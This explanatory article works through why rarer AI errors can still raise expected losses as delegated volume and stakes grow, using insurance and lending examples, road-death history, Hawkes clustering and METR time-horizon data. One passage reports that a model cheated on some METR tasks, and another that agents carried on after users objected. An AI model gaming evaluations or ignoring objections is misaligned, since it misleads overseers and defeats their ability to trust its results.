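# Why rarer AI errors can bring larger expected losses as delegated stakes grow

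## How expected loss depends on error rate, volume and stakes

The expected loss from a set of decisions is the probability-weighted average of the total loss that errors in those decisions could cause. When people hand decisions to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the expected loss depends on how often the system errs, how many decisions it handles and how much loss each error causes. Better AI systems err less often, but their users may respond by giving them more work, and more consequential work, so the expected loss can rise or fall.

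A hypothetical company lets an AI system settle 10,000 insurance claims a year. The system gets 2% of them wrong and each error costs $500, so the company loses $100,000 a year. A later system gets only 0.2% wrong, and the company gives it 40,000 claims a year, including large commercial ones, which raises the average cost of an error to $20,000. Errors fall from 200 to 80 a year, but the yearly loss rises to $1.6 million, because the fourfold growth in volume and fortyfold growth in the cost of an error outweigh the tenfold drop in the error rate.

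### Terms and scope

Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise have made or checked. Four quantities determine the expected loss if they are unrelated to one another across decisions.

| Quantity | Meaning | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | The number of decisions delegated in a given period | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Error rate | The share of delegated decisions that the system gets wrong | 2% | 0.2% |
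| Propagation probability | The chance that an error takes effect before anyone catches it | 100% | 100% |
| Stake | The loss that follows if a decision is wrong and the error takes effect | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss | The product of the four | $100,000 | $1,600,000 |

Losses can rise as errors become rarer, but they don't have to. If an error still cost $500, the later system would have lost the company only $40,000. Its losses exceed the earlier system's only when an error costs more than $1,250. In general, the outcome depends on how fast the error rate, volume and stakes change, and just as much on checking. If reviewers caught 95% of the later system's errors, the loss would be $80,000, less than with the earlier system.

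Expected loss is a gross figure. Whether delegation pays also depends on what the alternative would have lost and what the delegated work earns, so a rising loss does not show that the company delegated too much. If its own staff had handled the same 40,000 claims and got 1% wrong, for example, their errors would have cost it $8 million.

An error here means an unintentional mistake, such as a misread invoice or a wrong dose. The argument excludes misuse, where a person directs the system to do harm, and misaligned goals, where the system pursues an end that nobody intended. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction and rates severe harm from mistakes as significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. That ranking may well be right, but losses from mistakes could grow a great deal without changing it.

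### The history of the formula

By the early eighteenth century, writers on games of chance were valuing the risk of losing a sum as that sum times the chance of losing it. In the standard reference for engineers, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible scenario yields a triplet of description, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Adding up the scenarios' probabilities in order, from the most damaging to the least, produces a "risk curve", which gives the chance of suffering at least any given amount of damage.

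The expected loss is the mean of that curve, found by multiplying each probability by its damage and adding the products. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the mean as a definition of risk. They called "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1.6 billion has the same expected loss as the 80 errors in the opening example, but hardly any company would consider them the same risk. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter for engineers, accordingly presents expected value as a simple case and the set of triplets as the more general definition.

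Mean loss is useful here because it splits into factors that people can measure separately, so they can check whether stakes are growing faster than error rates are falling. It is less useful when a few very large losses make up most of the average.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, still credit Kaplan and Garrick with the product of probability and severity. They use it to score the safety of AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing bookings. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the breach. They leave this score out of their overall reliability figure because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. In their customer-service test, the newest models broke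 rules much less often than older ones, and the most common breaches were wrong charges and refunds.

Their severity scale runs from 0.25 for a minor breach to 1 for a grave one, so the worst breach counts four times as much as the mildest, while the stake in the opening example grew by a factor of forty. Such a score can be used to track how an agent behaves on a fixed set of tasks, but not to measure what happens when the operator gives the same agent larger accounts.

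### From an error to a loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, set out a version of the formula that isolates the step between a mistake and its consequences. For a single decision:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is the severity of the harm, and A is the level of automation, from 0, where people decide everything, to 1, where the system acts alone. The propagation probability, P(H | F, A), is the chance that a failure turns into harm at that level of automation. If decisions that do no harm cause no loss, expected loss is the chance of harm times the average severity of harm. If harm comes only from failures that someone or something carries out, the chance of harm is the chance of failure times the propagation probability. Expected loss is then the product of the chance of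 failure, the propagation probability and the average severity of harm.

Their worked example is a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month, with a 3% failure rate and a loss of $50,000 whenever a failure does harm. The figures are invented, but they show how much the loss depends on the middle term, the share of failures that get through. If people review every approval above $10,000, 15% of failures get through and the lender loses $225,000 a month. If the pipeline runs almost unattended, 85% get through and the lender loses $1,275,000 a month.

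If the lender buys a model that fails half as often and therefore drops the reviews, the monthly loss rises to $637,500, nearly three times the loss with the worse model and reviewers, even though the volume and stake are unchanged. Without reviews, the failure rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.53% to match that lower loss. Srivastava and Sah put the cost of the reviewers at $100,000 a month, and counting that saving raises the break-even rate only to about 0.76%.

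The formula also holds only if the failure rate is independent of the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah concede that it may not be: a firm might test a highly automated system more thoroughly, or such a system might meet more unusual cases because it handles more cases overall. Their main case study is less convincing than their algebra. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. Srivastava and Sah work backwards from that loss to a 98% probability of failure per release. But a single loss can't show how likely the failure was, because a one-in-a-thousand fault would have cost Knight the same amount when it occurred. The episode does illustrate propagation, since the software placed orders faster than anyone managed to stop it.

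AI agents make this term more important. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, states that agents' failures can cause more harm than those of systems that only produce text or images for people to review, because agents act directly on other systems or the physical world and people have fewer chances to intervene. Errors can also pass from one agent to another, although evidence of this from deployed systems was limited at the time of the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that AI systems became generally more reliable after January 2025, which led to far more commercial use, but in February 2026 they knew of no combination of methods that ensured the reliability critical domains require.

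*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of recorded incidents, describes how users lose the chance to intervene. More autonomous agents could take several steps that built on a mistake without the user seeing that anything was wrong. Users often regained control only once a consequential action had begun or finished. Some agents acted faster than anyone could react, and others never paused for approval.

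Human involvement does not bring the propagation probability to zero either. Among the less autonomous agents, intervention most often failed because the agent carried on, or went further, after the user had objected. People also pass on errors they could have caught. Deloitte's A$440,000 report for an Australian government department, for example, contained fabricated references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Estimating the propagation probability requires records of near misses, because a collection of incidents leaves out the errors that someone caught in time. Srivastava and Sah point out that aviation collects such records systematically and most users of AI do not.

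### Why multiplying averages can mislead

The simple product assumes that a system is as likely to err on an expensive decision as on a cheap one. Where that is false, the product gives the wrong answer, sometimes by a wide margin. Leaving propagation aside, the exact relation is:

Average loss per decision = average error rate × average stake + covariance of error rate and stake

The covariance measures whether error rate and stake tend to rise together across decisions. It is the average, over all decisions, of the error rate's deviation from its mean multiplied by the stake's deviation from its mean. It is positive when the system errs more often on high-stakes decisions and negative when it errs more often on low-stakes ones.

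Suppose a company delegates 1,000 decisions, of which 990 have a stake of $10 and 10 have a stake of $100,000. A system with a uniform 5% error rate has an expected loss of $50,495. A newer system has an error rate of 0.6% on the $10 decisions and 6% on the $100,000 decisions. Its average error rate is 0.65%, about an eighth of the old one, but its expected loss is $60,059. Multiplying the average error rate by the average stake and the number of decisions gives only about $6,600, because this leaves out the covariance between error rate and stake.

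The company might not notice for some time, because a batch that includes ten large decisions, each with a 6% error rate, has a 54% chance of containing no large errors. The expected loss in a batch without large errors is about $59.

If the newer system's two error rates were reversed, to 6% on the routine decisions and 0.6% on the large ones, its average error rate would be 5.9% and its expected loss would be $6,594. It would make nine times as many errors as it does with its original rates but lose about a ninth as much money.

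Srivastava and Sah's formula avoids the problem because its last term averages severity over harmful errors only. For the newer system, that average is about $9,180, while the average stake over all 1,000 decisions is about $1,010. The formula stays exact as long as its user estimates severity from harmful errors, but the problem returns if they estimate it from all the decisions the system handles.

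Medical tests of chatbots suggest that the covariance can be positive, with errors more common where the stakes are higher. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems in July 2026, with 50 questions at each of three levels of risk. Physicians judged whether each answer was clinically acceptable without knowing which model had written it. The acceptable share fell from 96% at low risk to 90% at moderate risk and 78% at high risk for ChatGPT-5.5, from 92% to 84% to 68% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 88% to 76% to 58% for Grok 4.1. Four of ChatGPT's five major safety errors were on high-risk questions. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports a steeper decline for ChatGPT, from 93.3% to 80.0% to 63.3%.

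Xiao and colleagues deliberately balanced their questions rather than trying to match the mix that patients really ask. In real use, the average would probably look better but be less useful as a warning. If 90% of enquiries were low-risk, 8% moderate and 2% high, ChatGPT-5.5 would give an unacceptable answer about 5% of the time overall, but 22% of the time when the patient needed emergency care.

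The pattern is not universal. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 50 written cases in August 2026. The models sent the patient to an emergency department in 93% to 100% of their answers to true emergencies, but were right only 51.5% to 87.9% of the time when the patient could safely stay at home. Most of the errors in these milder cases would have led to an unnecessary appointment. Because errors were less common where the stakes were higher (a negative covariance), the overall error rate overstates the danger here, though the reviewing urologists rated advice in 3.1% of all answers as dangerous.

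The error rate on dangerous cases seems to depend heavily on whether they look dangerous. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that OpenAI's consumer health tool did worst at both ends of the urgency scale. It misjudged 64.8% of non-urgent cases and 51.6% of emergencies, compared with 7.0% and 23.1% for the two levels in between. The emergency figure is based on only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test with strokes, anaphylaxis, meningitis and torn aortas, the tool missed no emergencies in 128 answers.

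## The growth rates at which expected loss rises

Expected loss at a given moment is the product of volume, error rate, propagation probability and average stake. The average stake covers only the errors that take effect, as in Srivastava and Sah's formula. Whether expected loss grows depends on how fast each factor changes.

### The growth condition

Suppose that volume, propagation probability and average stake grow exponentially at rates v, p and s, while the error rate shrinks exponentially at rate r. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so:

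Expected loss at time t = starting loss × e^((v + p + s − r)t)

Expected loss rises exactly when v + p + s is greater than r. The starting values don't affect whether it rises or falls, so expected loss can rise even for a system that almost never errs.

These are continuous rates, which can be added together, unlike annual percentage changes. The difference is large when change is fast. For example, if volume grows by 100% in a year while the error rate falls by 60%, the number of errors falls by a fifth, whereas adding the percentages would give a 40% rise.

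Doubling times avoid this trap. A quantity that doubles every D months grows at a rate of ln 2 / D per month, where ln 2 is about 0.693, and one that halves every D months shrinks at the same rate. If the propagation probability is constant, dividing the condition by ln 2 gives:

1/(volume doubling time) + 1/(stake doubling time) > 1/(error halving time)

The left side minus the right side is 1 divided by the doubling time of the expected loss. If the difference is negative, the expected loss is halving.

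Suppose the error rate halves every 8 months and volume doubles every 12. If stakes double every 18 months, expected loss doubles every 72 months, because 1/12 + 1/18 − 1/8 = 1/72. If stakes double every 36 months, the sum is −1/72, and expected loss halves every 72 months. Expected loss is constant if stakes double every 24 months.

| Change after 72 months | Stakes double every 18 months | Stakes double every 36 months |
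|---|---|---|
| Volume | 64 times | 64 times |
| Error rate | 1/512 | 1/512 |
| Average stake | 16 times | 4 times |
| Number of errors per year | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Loss per decision | 1/32 | 1/128 |
| Loss per year | 2 times | 1/2 |

Errors fall eightfold in both cases, so someone who counted only errors would see no difference between them. In the first case, expected loss would stay constant if errors halved every 7.2 months instead of 8, and in the second, if they halved every 9 months. An analyst who misjudged the halving time by little more than a tenth could therefore be wrong about whether expected loss is rising or falling.

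Both cases leave out changes in checking. Srivastava and Sah describe these with an elasticity, the percentage by which expected loss rises when automation rises by 1%. They expect it to be higher where people cannot reverse a failure, as in robotic surgery, but they have no measured values. If the elasticity were 2, automation growing by 5% a year would add about 10 percentage points to the annual growth rate of the expected loss.

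A rising propagation probability can't keep adding to the growth in expected loss, because it cannot exceed 100%, so its effect is more like a single jump. In the lending example, removing most of the human review raised the share of failures that got through from 15% to 85%, which is two and a half doublings. If errors halve every 8 months, the lender needs 20 months of progress to offset that increase.

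### Floors under errors and ceilings on stakes

Exponential trends rarely continue forever. An error rate may level off, for example because some instructions are ambiguous or some records are wrong. Any sustained growth in stakes then raises the expected loss, unless volume or propagation falls fast enough to compensate.

Expected loss can start to rise well before the error rate reaches its floor. Suppose stakes double every 9 months and the error rate falls from 2% towards a floor of 0.02%, with the excess over the floor halving every 8 months. The loss falls for 29 months, to 84% of its starting level, and then begins to rise. By month 72 it is about three times its starting level, whereas without the floor it would have halved. When the loss begins to rise, the error rate is 0.18%, which is nine times the floor and still falling, so the error rate alone would not show that the loss had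 started to grow.

Stakes can have a ceiling too. An insurer can't pay more on a claim than the policy limit, and a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose that in the case where stakes double every 18 months, they stop growing after 72 months, at 16 times their starting level. Expected loss has doubled by then. After that, only volume and the error rate change, so expected loss halves every 24 months and returns to its starting level at month 96.

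Once stakes reach a ceiling, expected loss falls only if the error rate falls faster than volume grows. If volume doubled every 6 months and the error rate halved every 8, the loss would still double every 24 months, even with stakes flat. If the error rate had also stopped falling, the loss would grow at the same rate as volume.

### Why road deaths rose and then fell

Road traffic provides a long record of growing use alongside falling risk per kilometre. Each harm counted is one death, so the stake is constant, and total deaths rise when traffic grows at a faster rate than deaths per kilometre fall. In many heavily motorised countries, deaths rose from about 1945 to about 1970 and then fell, in some by 70% to 80%.

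Siem Oppe, in *The development of traffic and traffic safety in six developed countries* (1991), argued that the fall in deaths needed no special explanation. He modelled traffic as an S-shaped (logistic) curve that levels off at a maximum, and deaths per kilometre as an exponential decline. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is highest at the start and falls throughout. It equals k × (1 − share of the maximum reached), where k is the initial rate. Deaths peak when traffic growth has slowed to r, the rate at which deaths per kilometre are falling, which happens when traffic reaches a share 1 − r/k of its maximum. If k is 10% a year and r is 5%, deaths peak when traffic is at half its maximum.

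Deaths inevitably peak in this model because traffic growth slows. Steady improvement alone would not produce a peak. Brüde and Elvik (2015) point out in *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities* that if traffic grew by 6% a year forever and the fatality rate fell by 5% a year, deaths would never stop rising.

They also tested whether the trends before the peak could explain it. For six countries, they fitted curves to the years before the peak and extended them. Norway's earlier trends pointed to a peak of 611 road deaths in 1985, but deaths actually peaked at 560 in 1970. The difference came from faster improvement in safety, as the fatality rate fell by 2.8% a year until 1970 and by 5.2% a year afterwards. Slower traffic growth can't account for it, because by 2013 Norwegians were driving 42.5 billion vehicle-kilometres a year, well above the 30.8 billion that the earlier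 trend implied.

Denmark fits Oppe's account better. Projecting its earlier trends gives a peak within a year of the true date, but with far fewer deaths than actually occurred. Across the six countries, Brüde and Elvik found more support for a change in trend, and they warned governments not to expect a turning point without new safety policies. Similarly, a falling error rate in delegated decisions does not guarantee that losses will peak, and even if a peak is certain, its date depends on what people do in the meantime.

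### Loss per decision, per year and in total

"The risk is falling" can refer to at least three quantities. The expected loss per decision grows at p + s − r. The yearly loss also depends on the volume of decisions, so it grows at v + p + s − r. The total loss adds up all the years so far, so it can level off but never fall.

In the example above, when stakes double every 18 months, the loss per decision falls to 1/32 of its starting level over 72 months, but the yearly loss doubles. Conversely, a company that takes back half of its delegated decisions, mostly routine ones, might raise its loss per decision by 50% but cut its yearly loss by 25%.

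Each measure suits a different question. Someone deciding whether to delegate one more task needs the loss per decision, and an insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs the yearly loss. The total loss matters most when losses are irreversible, because later good years can't undo them.

Total losses can differ greatly between paths that both end in falling losses. If stakes double every 36 months and nothing interrupts the trends, the yearly loss falls from the start, and all future losses add up to about 8.7 years of loss at the starting rate. If stakes double every 18 months and reach their ceiling after 72 months, the yearly loss rises until then and falls afterward. The total is about 14.4 years of loss at the starting rate, with about 60% of it coming before the peak.

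The yearly number of recorded AI incidents has risen, while the number per use has fallen. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) sought an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They built an index of incidents from press reports, lawsuits and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and an index of usage from numbers of users, messages, computation and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 incidents rose 3.77-fold and usage 19.26-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

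Usage doubled every 5.6 months, incidents per use halved every 10.2 months, and the yearly number of incidents doubled every 12.5 months. The yearly loss would have fallen only if the average loss per incident had dropped by more than 73%. Trout and colleagues think the largest losses from single incidents were growing, but that is weak evidence about the average.

The evidence that the incident rate fell is stronger than the evidence for how fast it fell. Removing any one data series put the 2025 rate at between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. Only one comparison used a single company's figures for both incidents and usage. OpenAI's enforcement actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while its daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the rate fell by only about 12%. The index also mixes real harms with blocked attempts at misuse and unproven legal claims, so it is at best a rough guide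 to accidental errors.

The yearly number of AI incidents can fall while the cumulative total keeps rising. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, or 744 over the three years. If the next year's count fell to 300, the yearly number would be down 17%, but the total would rise to 1,044.

### When one incident makes another more likely

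The discussion so far assumes that each error is independent of earlier ones. In practice, a coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may lead it to misread the next test too.

Statisticians describe such chains with a Hawkes process, a model in which every event temporarily raises the chance of another. Alan Hawkes introduced it in 1971, and seismologists adapted it to earthquakes and their aftershocks. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, explain it in terms of a branching ratio, η, the average number of further events that each event triggers directly. Those events trigger η more each, so one spontaneous event leads on average to 1 + η + η² + …, or 1/(1 − η), events including itself. In the long run:

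Event rate = background rate / (1 − η)

A branching ratio of 0.5 doubles the number of incidents that the background rate alone would produce, and a ratio of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or above, the long-run rate has no finite value.

A constant branching ratio η raises the loss by a constant factor without changing the growth condition, while a rising ratio adds to the loss's growth rate. If η climbs from 0.5 to 0.75 over 24 months, the multiplier doubles from 2 to 4. In the example where stakes double every 36 months, the loss would rise by about 59% over those two years instead of falling by 21%, provided that the effects of each incident fade quickly compared with the change in η.

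If a more reliable system is also less likely to build on its own mistakes, a fall in its error rate reduces both the background rate and the branching ratio. Starting from a branching ratio of 0.5, halving both cuts incidents to a third of their original number.

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) applied this model to AI agents. They distinguish false beliefs about a project from invalid actions, and let each kind of incident raise the chance of both. The model holds the severity of incidents fixed, so clustering adds incidents without making them more severe. In the loss formula, clustering acts like a higher error rate and does not change the average stake. If incidents late in a chain did more damage, the model would understate the loss.

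Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict later ones, using 163 sessions of coding agents working on five software projects. They fitted models to some sessions and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. The model with a memory of earlier incidents predicted the timing of errors better than one without, by 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). The model with memory also did better on a second dataset of 950 benchmark runs.

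This is fairly weak evidence that incidents cause one another. Only 23 of the 52 test incidents followed an earlier one in the same session, and the researchers chose the larger test set after exploring the data. On their earlier, smaller test set, the 95% interval for the improvement included zero. Hard tasks could also produce clusters of errors without one error leading to the next. Because the memory restarts with each session or run, the results do not show whether an incident at one company makes an incident at another more likely.

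In simulations, Yan and colleagues trained a supervising program to decide when a human should take over from an AI agent. When they tripled the strength of the chain effect, from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal level, the share of time under human control rose from 0.9% to 73.6% in runs that began with the AI in charge. Incidents fell slightly, from 5.6 to 5.1 per run, because the researchers assumed that human checking weakens the chains. The overall score still got worse because it also includes penalties for supervision and project instability.

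The cost of human control mattered at least as much. Raising its fixed cost from 75% to 125% of the normal level cut the share of time humans were in control from 76% to 14%, and incidents rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per run.

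## How fast AI error rates are falling

Applying the growth condition requires knowing how fast the error rate is falling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has results for models dating back to 2019, but they measure the length of task an agent can complete rather than how often it errs. A simple formula converts task lengths into error rates, but the result depends heavily on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

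### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

The suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to try them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Researchers estimate the rest. Each agent attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

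Success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a tenth if β is 0.6.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which its success rate was 50%, but its reliability varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

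*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days and the 80% horizon about every 204 days, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. Growth then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR reported from a larger task suite that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown nearly sevenfold a year.

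These growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some of the times come from one or two people and others are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for that uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth condition depends on rates, not starting values, so an error that only shifts the horizons does not affect it. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the rate, and ErnestScribbler could not rule this out.

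### Measurements since early 2026

By early 2026 the best agents succeeded at most of METR's task suite, which left few tasks that could be used to distinguish between them. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advised against taking the 12 hours literally. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

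A month later METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Someone who delegated the work would presumably count cheating as an error, which favours the lowest figure.

In November 2026, METR published a new version of its measurements, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Agents continued to improve exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new tests of AI systems,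 METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Progress may have sped up again. Earlier that month, METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. It also discloses that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations.

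It is also unclear how far any acceleration extends beyond code and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those fields, where computers can check answers automatically, which lets developers train models on the results. Many delegated decisions, such as whether an insurance claim is honest, have no automatic check.

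### From time horizons to error rates

The simplest conversion assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work that a task contains. Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that this model fits METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve does, with one free parameter instead of two. Under this model, the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks completes 81% of two-hour tasks.

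Ord's proposed explanation is that a long task may consist of many subtasks, and failing any one of them may ruin the whole task. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord later changed his mind. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data in 2026 with a Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter, k, to the constant-hazard model:

Success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord put the typical value at about 0.6 for AI agents, compared with about 0.37 for humans. He noted that k had changed little as models improved and that progress had come almost entirely from longer horizons.

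The shape parameter matters most for tasks far from the horizon, as these failure rates from the formula show.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the horizon | 0.7% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| 1/10 of the horizon | 6.7% | 16.0% | 25.6% |
| 1/2 of the horizon | 29.3% | 36.7% | 41.5% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 93.8% | 79.7% | 68.6% |

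If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do worse on short tasks and better on long ones. The human figure may be partly an artefact, because METR's human results combine people of different ability, and Ord pointed out in 2025 that such a mixture can make the hazard rate appear to fall.

On tasks much shorter than the horizon, the Weibull formula simplifies to:

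Failure rate ≈ 0.69 × (t/h)^k

Each time the horizon doubles, the failure rate on a task of fixed length is multiplied by 2^(−k). At k = 0.6 that factor is 0.66, so doubling the horizon removes only about a third of the failures. The horizon has to grow 3.2-fold to halve the failure rate. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the failure rate halves about every 218 days (131/0.6).

| Shape parameter | Failures removed when the horizon doubles | Time for errors to halve | Time for errors to fall tenfold |
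|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 131 days | 435 days |
| 0.9 | 46% | 146 days | 484 days |
| 0.6 | 34% | 218 days | 725 days |

In 2025, Ord calculated that each further tenfold cut in the failure rate would take about two years, assuming a constant hazard and horizons that double every seven months. The estimate still holds at k = 0.6, but by coincidence. Each doubling removes fewer errors than Ord assumed, but horizons have grown fast enough to offset this.

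The growth condition depends on the same parameter, k. Suppose that volume doubles every 12 months while propagation and task length stay constant. Expected loss then rises if stakes double in less than about 18 months at k = 0.6, or in less than about 7 months at k = 1.

### How certain the conversion is

Hamilton's estimates of k for the best models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. On short tasks, β in METR's logistic curve plays the same role as k. In the original paper, the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon, which implies a β between about 0.77 and 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6.

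That low value comes in large part from a few failures on very easy tasks. In a test of its own method, METR changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This made the curve steeper, with a β above 0.9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. If the steeper slope applied generally, errors would halve in about 140 days instead of 218.

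Dropping the easy failures would be a mistake when predicting errors on short, routine work, because those are the errors being predicted. They may also behave differently from failures on hard tasks. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5% however short the task, an idea from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. With such a cap, the error rate would stay at or above 0.5% even as horizons grew longer.

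The power law also fits poorly over part of the range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI from the data, rather than assuming its form. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Giving an agent 5-minute jobs instead of 20-minute ones may therefore not reduce its failures much.

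The curves are of little use at very high reliability because they disagree so much. The Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, and the data can't show which is right.

If the doubling of speed at Anthropic carried over to time horizons, errors would halve in about 109 days at k = 0.6, or in 73 to 168 days across the range METR gave. But METR's estimate was about capabilities in general, and nobody has shown that error rates on ordinary work improve at the same pace.

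### When tasks lengthen along with the horizon

These halving times assume that people keep delegating tasks of the same length. The failure rate depends only on t/h, the length of the task relative to the horizon. If people lengthen tasks in proportion to the horizon, the failure rate per task does not fall. This holds for any value of k, and for METR's logistic curve as long as β is constant.

At k = 0.6, an agent with a 5-hour horizon fails on 16% of half-hour tasks. When its horizon reaches 10 hours, it fails on 11% of half-hour tasks, but if its users have moved on to one-hour tasks, it still fails on 16% of its tasks.

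In between, the two growth rates offset each other:

1/(error halving time) = k × [1/(horizon doubling time) − 1/(task-length doubling time)]

If task length doubles every 262 days, half as fast as the horizon, the error rate halves every 437 days, or a little over 14 months. With volume doubling every 12 months, expected loss would rise even if stakes stayed constant. If tasks lengthened faster than horizons, the error rate would rise.

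Longer tasks also mean fewer tasks for the same amount of work. Suppose a company delegates 1,000 hours of work and 16% of tasks fail. Half-hour tasks would produce 320 failures. One-hour tasks would produce 160, but each would waste twice as much work, so the company would lose 160 hours either way. If a failure wastes only the time spent on the task, lengthening tasks does not by itself raise the loss from a fixed amount of work, but it does cancel the gain that the better agent would have brought.

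### Whether agents become less error-prone as a task goes on

Taken literally, a k below 1 means an agent's failure rate falls the longer it works without failing. A manager might conclude that long tasks need checking mainly at the start, and that splitting them up is harmful. For example, an agent with a 10-hour horizon and k = 0.6 would fail 16% of one-hour tasks, but it would fail at least one of ten independent 6-minute tasks 35% of the time.

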